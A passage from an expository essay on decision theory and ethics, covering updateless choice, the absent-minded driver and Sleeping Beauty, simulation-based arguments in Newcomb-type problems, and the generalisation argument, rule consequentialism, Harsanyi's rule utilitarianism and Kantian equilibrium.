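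Demski suggests one way to make this exact. An agent's choices conflict if some other procedure would be better from her point of view in at least one of the situations where she chooses, and worse in none. The choices of the guard and the inmate who both defect in the earlier example conflict by this definition, because each would get $1 more if both cooperated. Taking Right in Bomb does not create a conflict. Changing to Left would help the agent in the cases where Left is empty, but it would be much worse from the point of view of the agent who sees the bomb.

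Similarly, Demski accepts that an agent in counterfactual mugging may refuse to pay Omega if she cares only about what she gets in the real world, and so treats how the coin landed as relevant to what she values. The demand for shared purposes therefore allows both paying and refusing. It supports paying only if the agent still cares, after tails, about what she would have received after heads.

Demski also admits that updateless choice has a drawback that CDT and EDT avoid. An adviser who follows EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs and options, and one who follows CDT also needs causal information. The updateless agent needs a prior as well, and the points at which she chooses do not supply one. Every calibrated problem has an updateless procedure that does best, but no single procedure does best in all of them, so the designer must first choose a prior.

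### Caring about oneself now

Wei Dai favours updateless choice but thinks that one version of the Bomb objection works against it, at least for human beings. This version again assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, so an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. In the comment on MacAskill's critique, Dai imagines that she is selfish in the sense that she cares only about what happens to the individual making this choice. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she has chosen, so her choice of box makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She therefore does better to take Right, however likely she is to be the simulation.

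An updateless agent cannot have such selfish values, because she assigns utility to complete histories of the world. A history includes everything that happens to the real person and to the simulation, but does not mark either of them as "me". As the simulation, she will therefore take Left to save the real person $100, so in effect she has to care about her copies. Dai thinks people plausibly do have some selfish values, though there may be no reason to give them to an AI.

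Another commenter objects that, before opening her eyes, even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agrees, but points out that she did not bind herself. Dai therefore accepts that taking Right is rational for her, given what she cares about, and sees no answer unless someone can show something wrong with caring about oneself in this way.

The commenter suggests that she could become updateless from now on, with a utility function that counts only copies who failed to bind themselves and have seen the bomb. She would then take Right without giving up the theory. Dai replies that this would change her values. She would go from caring about herself to caring about everyone who fits a certain description, which might seem alien to her.

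## Recovering the best policy by asking where one is

The selfish agent facing the bomb took Right because she might be the real person and not the predictor's simulation. But an agent with the same uncertainty might also be the simulation, in which case her act causes the prediction. If she cares about the outcome whoever receives it, she could follow CDT and still do what the best policy prescribes. Game theorists studied a simpler form of this uncertainty, with no predictor, in the 1990s.

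### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he must take the second motorway exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same, and when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

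His policy can only be a single probability *p* of continuing at any junction he reaches. Its value is:

4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, always exiting is worth 0, and tossing a fair coin is worth 1.25. Randomising helps because the driver needs to act differently at two places he cannot tell apart. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* compares the case to Newcomb's problem, except that here the two choices are correlated only because his memory is imperfect.

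His plan can seem wrong when he reaches a junction and reconsiders. Suppose first that he cannot randomise, so he planned to continue. Under that plan he will pass both junctions, and he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach a junction, and his preferences have not changed. If he infers that he would also have exited at an earlier junction, he must be at the first one, so he should continue.

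Randomising does not remove the conflict. With the best policy he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of being at the first. If he now picks a new *p* for this junction and any later one, its value is:

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. He expects 1.8 from switching to that policy and only 1.6 from keeping to his plan.

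### What he controls at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein offer a resolution that they call the "modified multiself" approach. The driver decides only what to do here, and assumes that at any other junction he will follow his original policy. The values are then:

Exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan of continuing with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the approach to several players and show that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

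Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations at the bar and at the junction differ, but deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver at one junction cannot determine what he does at the other. Itzhak Gilboa similarly treats the driver as two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. Joseph Halpern proposes that the driver reconsiders only at the first junction, where the best policy still looks best. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, avoid the conflict by having players commit to their strategies before the game.

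Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, remain undecided. They ask why the driver should treat a change of act as a one-time exception when he will face the same circumstances at the next junction. If he assumes that his present choice also determines his later choices but not his earlier ones, the only policy he will not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. Evaluated at the bar, that policy is worth only about 1.19.

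This alternative is an awkward compromise. If his choice here is good evidence of his choice at a later junction, it is equally good evidence of his choice at an earlier one. A causal theorist can ignore the evidence in both directions, and an evidential theorist can use it in both, but it is hard to justify using it in only one.

### Thirding and halving

The driver's probability of 3/5 is open to dispute. The standard example of this kind of dispute is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

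*Halvers* answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake whatever happened. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because a third of her wakings over many repetitions would follow heads. In general, *thirding* makes the probability of being in a situation proportional to the expected number of times the agent is in it. *Halving*, in the form used here, keeps the prior probability of each complete course of events and divides it equally among the agent's occasions within it.

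The driver's 3/5 comes from thirding. With halving, he would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first junction. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so under CDT he would no longer be content with the best policy. Under EDT, his choice of *p* is evidence about what he does at both junctions, and halving, rather than thirding, recommends the best policy. The table gives the probability of continuing that each combination recommends.

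| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| EDT | 0.53 | 0.67 |

To reach the best policy, CDT needs thirding and EDT needs halving. Under EDT with thirding, the driver counts his other choice twice, once by treating his act as evidence about it and again by giving more weight to journeys with more junctions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) discusses two alternatives to ex ante optimality for such problems, one combining EDT with this form of halving and the other using thirding.

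Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls it natural to test beliefs about one's location by whether they lead to reasonable acts. A bet described by Piccione and Rubinstein tests Beauty's decision theory as well as her probability for heads, so it doesn't settle by itself which probability is right. It amounts to offering her, at every waking, $1.10 if the coin landed heads against a loss of $1 if it landed tails. A halver who considers each bet separately expects to gain five cents and accepts, but she accepts twice after tails, so she loses 45 cents on average. A thirder declines. A halver who follows EDT also declines, because she treats accepting now as accepting at every waking and so calculates the same average loss of 45 cents.

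### The predictor's simulation

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may forecast the agent's choice by simulating her. If the simulation has the same experiences as the real agent, she cannot tell which of them she is. According to Cooper and colleagues, several writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, have used this uncertainty to argue that even a causal theorist should one-box.

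Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, one-boxing only loses her $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation exceeds 1/1,001, so a much smaller probability would be enough. An agent who follows FDT reasons that her choice settles both the forecast and the act. The agent here affects only one of them, through ordinary causation, and does not know which. For the argument to work, however, she must care how much money the real agent receives even if she is the simulation.

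The same reasoning can also apply to observations that an updateless agent would set aside. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega predicts what the agent would do after tails by simulating her and showing the simulation a coin that landed tails. When she sees tails, she may be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads, with a probability of 1/2 each. Paying is then worth $4,950 in expectation, as it was before the toss. She pays under CDT without disregarding what she sees, because she can no longer infer from seeing tails how the real coin landed. This requires Omega to mislead the simulation, whereas Nesov stipulated that Omega is honest.

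### When the predictor is often wrong

The choice between thirding and halving matters again if the predictor is fallible. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box with probability 0.5. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. An agent who one-boxes therefore finds the box full with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

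She might be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Thirding gives each of these a probability of 1/3. Halving gives heads 1/2 and divides the other half between the two possibilities after tails, so her probability of being the simulation is 1/4. With $1,000,000 at stake, she one-boxes either way. To see the difference, lower the large prize to $2,500 and leave the other at $1,000. Before the game, the policies are worth:

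One-boxing: 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875

Two-boxing: 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625

Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing once she is in front of the boxes is:

Thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167

Halving: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

The best policy is to one-box whenever the large prize exceeds $2,000. CDT with thirding has the same threshold, so she one-boxes here. CDT with halving requires a prize of more than $3,000, so with halving she takes both boxes.

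Thirding gives the right threshold because it counts every occasion on which her policy operates. Each game has 1.5 such occasions on average, and the $167 advantage is the $250 difference between the policies divided by 1.5. Halving gives the simulation too little weight because the simulation and the real agent must share the probability of tails. A causal theorist who wants the best policy therefore has a reason to adopt thirding, but this is not independent evidence that thirding is correct. A halver can reply that beliefs should not depend on which policy one hopes to recover.

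### Dependence on a policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends. They call a person or thing whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*. Simulations can model the dependence if the dependant's behaviour could be produced by sampling the agent's act a fixed number of times and applying a rule, possibly a random one, to the results. In every such problem, the ex ante optimal policies are among those that CDT with thirding permits. A policy is permitted if an agent who expects to follow it never has a causal reason to do anything else.

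Sampling an agent's choices a fixed number of times can't reproduce every kind of dependence on its policy. Suppose someone always helps an agent who chooses by tossing a fair coin, but never helps an agent who is certain to choose one way or the other. The coin tosser's samples will sometimes all be the same, just like those of an agent who is certain. A helper who relies on the samples therefore can't always treat the two agents differently.

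The case of the twins Theodora and Dorothea shows how the method works and where it needs extending. Theodora chooses twice under a memory drug, and Dorothea chooses once. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. In one version, Theodora tends to choose as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. Dorothea can model her as running three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and going against it with probability 1/6. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so under thirding the probability that she is the real one is 1/7.

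In a second version, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 0.2 chance of making her choose at random. The chance that Theodora cooperates at both wakings equals the chance that Dorothea cooperates after taking the drug. If Dorothea's policy is to cooperate with probability *p*, Theodora's probability of cooperating at each waking is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1, and no fixed number of samples yields a square root.

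The general method of Cooper and colleagues handles this without simulations. It weights the probability of being each dependant by how strongly that dependant's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. It also adjusts the effects that the agent's act would have if she were that dependant. With one choice of weights, Dorothea assigns probability 1/6 to being herself, where cooperating leaves her 2 worse off, and 5/6 to being Theodora at one of the wakings, where it leaves her 0.6 better off on average. Cooperating is therefore better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, and cooperating with certainty is also the best policy ex ante.

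The method works whenever the dependence is smooth, and when simulations do fit, it can reproduce the same beliefs. But it allows many choices of weights. In this problem, another calculation by Cooper and colleagues gives Dorothea a 1/3 probability of being herself and recommends the same policy. Ordinary beliefs about who and where one is should not be so adjustable. The numbers seem more like a way of encoding how Theodora's behaviour varies with Dorothea's than like Dorothea's evidence about her location.

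### Permitted policies that are not the best

In the version with three simulations, CDT with thirding permits Dorothea three policies.

| Probability of cooperating | Value ex ante |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to her, and the middle one is the worst. CDT permits both because it compares acts on one occasion while holding the rest of her policy fixed. In effect, she asks whether shifting her policy slightly would help. A very small shift makes almost no difference at either policy, because one is a smooth maximum in value and the other a smooth minimum.

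A simpler case shows how an agent can get stuck with a worse policy. Two exact copies must each press a button. They get 2 each if both press the left one, 1 each if both press the right one, and nothing if they differ. An agent who expects to press the right button has no causal reason to press the left, whichever copy she is. Piccione and Rubinstein find the same difficulty with a forgetful person whose two choices must fit together. The problem doesn't show up in the driver's case because he has only one permitted policy. In the other cases, the agent needs a further reason to choose the best permitted policy. Comparing the policies ex ante would give her one, but she would then be choosing a policy directly, which the appeal to her location was meant to make unnecessary.

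### Poisoned wine

Sometimes CDT does not permit the best policy. Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if her policy gave her any chance of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100, so her best policy is never to drink.

Suppose she expects to follow the policy, so the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking it would gain her 1. If she is somehow part of the predictor, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the wine alone. So if she gives any nonzero probability to being the real agent, she has a causal reason to drink, and CDT rules out the policy.

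The proof assumes only two things about her beliefs. First, an exact copy of her may exist, and she must give some probability to being that copy and think that her act makes the copy more likely to do the same. Second, she must give no probability to situations that cannot arise under her policy, such as holding poisoned wine when she is certain not to drink. Both assumptions are hard to reject, so changing her beliefs about where she is will not solve CDT's problem here.

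The problem arises because the prediction would change completely if her policy gave drinking any chance above zero, but a single departure from a policy of never drinking does not change it. If the predictor instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT with thirding would permit it.

Cooper and colleagues also need the copies to randomise independently. Suppose the agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in the box that her simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the simulation's random choices always match the real agent's, any box she takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. Yet if she expects to take neither, each box has a 50% chance of holding the $3. As the real agent, she would then expect to gain 50 cents by taking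 one, so CDT again rules out the best policy.

### When nobody runs a simulation

A predictor may work from DNA or a record of past choices, without simulating the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction. On this view, whether she could be a given entity depends only on how it behaves or functions, and something certain to act exactly as she does counts as a copy of her.

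This seems too generous. The agent notices that she is deliberating and looking at two boxes. If a simulation of her is detailed enough to do the same, she has a reason to doubt whether she is the agent or the simulation. A laboratory's reading of her genes may match her choice every time, but it doesn't deliberate or see boxes, so her own experience is strong evidence that she is not that reading.

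Her observations can cause the same problem when there really is another person like her. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear shoes of different colours. If an agent who sees red shoes concludes that she is not the twin in blue, then under CDT she should defect, although the twins' choices are as closely linked as before. She will cooperate only if she gives some probability to being a person who would see blue shoes. She is then setting aside an observation, as an updateless agent does, rather than being uncertain about where she is.

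The mathematics does not determine which dependants she could be, since Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open how the dependence arises. Applied to the multivitamin example, it would treat her genes as a dependant. The probabilities there, 0.6 with the vitamins and 0.4 without, would result if her genes "simulated" her a fifth of the time and were otherwise random. Thirding would then give her a probability of 1/6 of being her own genes. By taking the vitamins, she would gain 9 if she were her genes and lose 1 if she were not, so she would buy them for an expected gain of 1/6 × 9 − 5/6 × 1 = 2/3.

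No causal theorist will accept that result. To avoid it while still taking one box, the agent needs a reason to think she might be a prediction but could not be a gene. She has such a reason if the predictor runs a simulation that shares her experiences. If he only read her DNA, she has no more reason to think she might be his prediction than to think she might be her genes.

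## What if everyone did that?

The theories so far rely on a link between an agent's choice and what she hopes to gain from it, such as a cause, a correlation, a shared procedure or a simulation. The question "what if everyone did that?" is a moral test that requires no such link, because it sets aside what other people will in fact do.

*Act consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Greene and Levinstein apply it to Molly, a voter who thinks one candidate would do more for people's welfare but knows that her vote is very unlikely to decide the election. On this view, Molly may well be right to stay at home and do something more useful. Many people would call her a free rider and ask what would happen if all her candidate's supporters thought that way.

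### Singer and Hare

The philosopher Marcus Singer put this thought into a general form in 1955. His *generalisation argument* is that if it would be disastrous or undesirable for everyone to do something, then nobody ought to do it. *The Generalization Argument Defended* breaks the argument into two premises, the principle of consequences and the generalisation principle. For the conclusion to follow, they have to run like this:

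1. If it would be disastrous for everyone to do a certain thing, then not everyone ought to do it.
2. If not everyone ought to do it, then nobody ought to do it without adequate justification.
3. So if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it, nobody ought to do it without adequate justification.

The phrase "not everyone ought to do it" is ambiguous. Suppose 100 people could take a short cut across a lawn, and the grass will die if more than 20 do. The first premise supports "not everyone ought to cross" in the sense that it would be bad if all 100 crossed. The second premise is plausible only if the phrase means that some particular person ought not to cross, because then anyone just like that person ought not to either. But the fact that 100 crossings would be too many doesn't show that any particular person should keep off.

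Singer's second premise is close to a principle that R. M. Hare called *universalisability*. If an act is right for one person and wrong for another, their cases must differ in some way besides who they are. Hare and Singer disagreed about what to call the principle. Greene and Levinstein reserve "universalisability" for the principle and "generalisation" for Singer's argument.

Molly can satisfy universalisability and still stay at home, as long as she agrees that anyone else may do the same when one more vote would make no difference. Act consequentialists readily accept this requirement. Generalisation is more demanding because it holds her responsible for an outcome she knows will not occur.

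### Lyons's equivalence argument

In 1965 David Lyons argued that this extra demand disappears once we describe the act completely. Suppose each person who crosses the lawn gains 1, and the damage is 500 if more than 20 people cross. If all 100 people cross, the total is 100 − 500 = −400, so crossing seems wrong when we generalise. But if only five others will cross today, a sixth person raises the total from 5 to 6 without damaging the grass.

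The description "crossing the lawn" leaves out how many others cross, which affects the consequences. Suppose we instead describe the sixth person's act as "crossing when fewer than 20 others do". At most 20 people can do that on the same day, since a twenty-first would be crossing when 20 others do. Even if as many people as possible do it, they gain 20 and do no damage. Generalising therefore no longer rules out her act, and it agrees with a direct assessment of what the act adds.

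If Lyons is right, generalising cannot help utilitarianism answer its traditional critics. Feldman (2012), in *On the extensional equivalence of simple and general utilitarianism*, recalls that two of the most important objections to act utilitarianism concerned promises and punishment. Critics complained, for example, that the theory lets people break a solemn promise for a tiny gain in utility. By Lyons's reasoning, a utilitarian cannot answer that it would be terrible if everyone broke promises, because the act in question is "breaking a promise when that does slightly more good", which is as harmless when everyone does it as when one person does.

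The equivalence is less certain when the harm will happen anyway. The table compares the harm one crossing adds with the total harm from everyone whose act fits the same description.

| Description of the act | What one such act adds | Total from all such acts |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing beside exactly 5 others | 1 | 6 |
| Crossing beside exactly 20 others | −499 | −479 |
| Crossing beside exactly 99 others | 1 | −400 |

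When 99 others cross, no single person can save the grass, so each of the 100 gains 1 by crossing. Together they still lose 400, even though the description of each act includes what everyone else does. A defender of the equivalence could make the two assessments match by assigning each person an equal share of the damage, 5, so that each crossing counts as −4. But a crossing doesn't cause a loss of 4, because the lawn would be just as dead if that person had walked round.

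### Which facts about others count?

A consequentialist has no obvious reason to leave the number of other crossers out of the description, since the consequences depend on it. Someone who wants to forbid the sixth crossing needs another reason, and the natural one is fairness. The crossing is harmless only because most people keep off the grass, and some of them would have liked to save time too. If the description includes their restraint, the sixth person can take advantage of it without showing any herself.

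Ignoring every fact about other people would be worse. Greene and Levinstein mention a canoe that would sink if everybody sat in it at once, which is no reason for one person not to get in. Nobody could decide which side of the road to drive on without considering what other drivers do.

Smith's *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* uses Lyons's distinction between *maximising conditions*, where enough others contribute to a public good for it to exist without the agent's help, and *minimising conditions*, where so few contribute that her help would achieve nothing. The sixth person at the lawn is in maximising conditions. If 30 people have already killed the grass, the next person is in minimising conditions, and hardly anyone would expect her to walk round it. Crossing adds exactly 1 in both cases, so a difference in what the act causes cannot explain why only the sixth person seems to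 do wrong.

Fairness can explain the difference, because only the sixth person exploits other people's restraint. This suggests that a description of an act may mention that others are failing to do their part, but not that they are doing it. The proposal fits common opinion well. It also means that the bad consequences of everyone crossing do not by themselves make the sixth crossing wrong.

### Experiments on moral judgement

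In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) instead propose that people ask what would happen if everyone "felt free" to do the same. This explains why nobody condemns people for becoming dentists. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to. The judgment depends on the number of *interested parties*, meaning those who would do the act if they thought it permissible.

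In the main experiment, participants read about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook becomes available. It does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will. In one version, none of the other 19 people wants the hook. In the other, they all want it but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same effects either way. Of about 600 participants, 76% found it acceptable for John to use the hook when the others had no interest in it, but only 44% did when the others wanted it too.

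Levine and colleagues tested whether participants took the 19 refusals as a sign that the community disapproves of the hook. In this experiment, everyone else would like to use the hook but refuses out of loyalty to traditional fishing, unaware of any danger to the fish. When more than five hooks would destroy the fish, 51% of participants thought John could use his. When no number of hooks would do any harm, 93% thought so. The refusals were the same in both versions, so a local norm cannot account for the difference.

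Some followers of Immanuel Kant hold that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it. A further experiment suggests that participants were thinking more broadly, about everyone's welfare. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If the fishermen all used it too, they would be ruined, but the oil would still serve his purpose. Participants again judged him more harshly when the fishermen were interested in the oil.

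Most people did not always reason this way. When 350 participants each judged John's act for six different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted it and 18% always condemned it. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would begin to suffer. Children aged four to eleven showed a weaker version of the pattern in a story about a boy who takes a stone from a path. Of the 180 who judged the story both with and without other interested children, 143 gave the same answer twice. Another 26 objected only when other children also wanted stones, and 11 objected only when they didn't.

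In the three adult experiments with hooks, Levine and colleagues excluded the 39% to 50% of recruits who failed the control questions. The exclusions make sense, because someone who doubts that the others will refrain is judging a different act, but they leave it unclear how common the reasoning is.

The experiments also do not separate generalising from a dislike of free riding. When 19 people want the hook and hold back, John benefits from a restraint that he doesn't share. He exploits nobody when no number of hooks would do harm, because the others' restraint then protects nothing. A separate group was asked to explain why John's act was wrong in the version where everyone wanted the hook, and 86% accepted that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, while 56% accepted that it was unfair.

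The experiments also don't establish how people describe the act. Levine and colleagues point out that if John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle behind his act could be that everybody may use it, that everybody called John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July.

### Choosing a code of rules

Rule consequentialists look for the code of rules with the best consequences and then judge each act by that code, which avoids the problem of describing single acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement of the idea by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that although the rule should aim at the good of mankind, "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

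Early versions of rule consequentialism judged a code by what would happen if everybody complied with it. The best code for such a world would not include rules about punishing or deterring wrongdoers, since teaching them would take effort and nobody would need them. Brad Hooker, who developed the most influential modern version, therefore asks which code would have the highest expected value if 90% of people in each new generation *internalised* it. People who have internalised a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do. Hooker gives some priority to the worst off and counts the burden of teaching a code against it. If several codes tie, he chooses the one closest to conventional morality.

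Hooker can answer Lyons because he considers what would happen if people internalised a rule. People who had grown up with the rule "Break promises whenever that does slightly more good" would often misjudge the gains, and others would find it hard to rely on them, even though the rule may look harmless as a description of single acts. The best code probably contains a simpler and stricter rule about promises, so rule consequentialism need not collapse into act consequentialism.

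The 90% figure is a problem for Hooker's theory. Michael Ridge said it seemed arbitrary, and according to Greene and Levinstein, Hooker himself gave it as one of two reasons for not finally endorsing the theory. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain it as a compromise. The rate should be high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but low enough that the code needs serious provisions for people who reject it. They admit that these aims don't determine a rate of exactly 90%, but think an arbitrary rate does little harm if the resulting rules are plausible.

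Other rule consequentialists have tried to do without a fixed rate.

| Version | The best code is the one with the highest … |
|---|---|
| Hooker's fixed rate | expected value if 90% of people internalise it |
| Ridge's variable rate | average expected value over all levels of acceptance |
| Smith's optimum rate | expected value at whatever level of acceptance suits it best |
| Dale Miller's uniform moral education | expected value if everyone is taught it, however many accept it |

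Hooker and Fletcher show how Ridge's average can mislead. Suppose that code A is worth 100 whether 100%, 50% or 1% of people accept it. Code B is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the two lower levels. The averages are 100 and 101, so Ridge has to prefer code B, even though it is much worse unless everyone accepts it. Smith would also choose code B here, but for a better reason. She imagines one generation deciding what to teach the next, and how they teach a code can influence how many people accept it. They should choose code B if they can get everyone to accept it, but its value of 323 is irrelevant if they can't.

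Greene and Levinstein object that these refinements have moved away from the original question. When Molly wonders whether to vote, she isn't asking what to teach the next generation. A code taught to a whole generation also can't easily adapt when circumstances change. On a beach with few visitors, "feel free to take a pebble" is a good rule, but people who grew up with it may strip the beach if crowds arrive. A rule that covers every possible number of visitors would be harder to teach. Greene and Levinstein's own theory, generalised act consequentialism, returns to evaluating acts and generalises them over people who decide in similar ways.

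### When following the rules does harm

Critics often complain that rule consequentialists worship rules, because they keep to a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Richard Brandt, whose work Hooker builds on, replied that the best code would include a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the others when the stakes are high. That covers the worst cases, but if breaking a promise would do only slightly more good than keeping it, a rule consequentialist must still say one should keep it.

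*On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* addresses the worry that if rules matter only because of the good they do, it seems almost incoherent not to judge acts by the good they do. Hooker answers that his theory aims to find a principle that fits our considered moral convictions and justifies them impartially, not to maximise the good. Many of those convictions forbid certain acts even when they would do the most good. This answer removes the incoherence, but it also means that a code's good consequences do not by themselves make it right to follow the code, just as the success of one-boxers did not by itself make it rational to leave $1,000 behind.

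Rules chosen for a world of good people may also do harm in a worse one. Ridge's example is moral preaching. Preaching to one's neighbours is arrogant where 90% of people accept good rules, so a code designed for that society would presumably forbid it. But it may be a necessary evil in a society where only 60% accept them.

Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code doesn't need a special rule for this. It already requires people to do good for others up to some limit of self-sacrifice, so they should preach if nothing else they could do would help more. It also doesn't require kindness or self-denying restraint towards people who refuse to reciprocate, which discourages free riding. Ridge would instead include different rules for different levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher fear that where hardly anyone helps strangers, such a code would demand enormous sacrifices from the few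 who do.

Smith raises a deeper problem for any rule that depends on what others are doing. Three factories stand beside a river, which stays healthy as long as no more than one of them discharges its waste. Burning the waste is harmless but expensive. A sensible code might tell each owner to burn her waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise to discharge it. If all three discharge, each is following the code, and the river is ruined. If one discharges and two burn, each is again following the code, and the river stays healthy. Smith concludes that the code has no definite value, even if we know that everyone follows it. The rule "do whatever is best in your circumstances" has the same defect.

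Hooker ranks codes by *expected* value, so he could assign a probability to each pattern and average their values. But the code's ranking would then depend on a guess about how the owners would come to follow one pattern or the other.

The value of a code also depends on what people do if they reject it. Smith illustrates this with two people, one who accepts the code and one who doesn't. Three acts, A, B and C, are worth 90, 100 and 10 to society. Code 1 prescribes B and code 2 prescribes A. A is also the selfish act, and conventional morality prescribes C. Someone who rejects a code loses 5 to guilt, plus 25 to social disapproval if her act visibly breaks the code.

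| | The rejecter acts selfishly | The rejecter follows conventional morality |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 |
| Code 2 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

Code 2 is better if the rejecter is selfish, and code 1 if she is conventional. Smith considers this objection fatal, because she sees no way to find out what rejecters would do and no good reason to stipulate one answer. Her conclusion seems too strong for codes close to our own, since we can observe how people who reject them behave, but it is more convincing for codes that nobody has tried.

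### Rule utilitarianism as a joint strategy

The economist John Harsanyi used decision theory to restate rule utilitarianism. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given, including that of other utilitarians, and chooses the act that would do the most good. On Harsanyi's account, a rule utilitarian takes as given only the behaviour of people who are not rule utilitarians. She follows the strategy that would have the best results if all rule utilitarians followed it.

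Suppose all 100 people at the lawn are rule utilitarians who must decide without seeing or hearing from one another. The total is −400 if they all cross and 0 if they all keep off. They do better if each crosses with a probability of 0.1. Ten people then cross on average, and the chance that more than 20 do is about 0.08%, so the expected total is 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. No shared probability does much better. If they could draw lots for 20 places, they would gain 20.

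Now suppose 30 of the 100 are not rule utilitarians and will cross anyway. The grass will die whatever the other 70 do, so their best joint strategy is for all of them to cross and gain 70. Harsanyi therefore doesn't need a figure like 90%, because his rule utilitarians respond to how many people actually share their view. Smith's factory owners could likewise draw lots for the right to discharge waste, which would rule out the pattern that ruins the river.

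The account also suggests which facts about others a description may include. If people reach the lawn one at a time and can count those who have already crossed, the best joint strategy is "cross if fewer than 20 others have". Everyone can follow this rule, and the grass survives. But if they all choose at once, they cannot all follow the rule "cross, because the others will keep off", since the others would then be crossing too. So a description may include a fact about others if that fact would remain true when everyone who shares the strategy acts on it. By this standard, the sixth person to cross acted wrongly only if she relied on restraint that the joint strategy also required of her.

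### Kantian equilibrium

Harsanyi's rule utilitarians care about the total, but *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) applies a similar idea to people who care only about themselves. Economists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each person does what is best for herself given what the others do. In Roemer's alternative, each person asks which act she would most like everyone to take. If they all give the same answer and act on it, they are in a *simple Kantian equilibrium*. The name refers to Kant's principle that one should act only in ways one could want everyone to act.

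Suppose that ten people each choose an amount of effort *e*, and that each receives 0.4 times the total effort minus *e*²/2. Someone who takes the others' effort as given gains 0.4 from each extra unit of her own, while the cost of a further unit rises with *e*. She therefore stops at 0.4. If everyone does this, the total effort is 4 and each gets:

0.4 × 4 − 0.4²/2 = 1.52

Someone who asks what they should all do together reckons with a total effort of 10*e*. Her payoff is then 4*e* − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* is 4:

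0.4 × 40 − 4²/2 = 8

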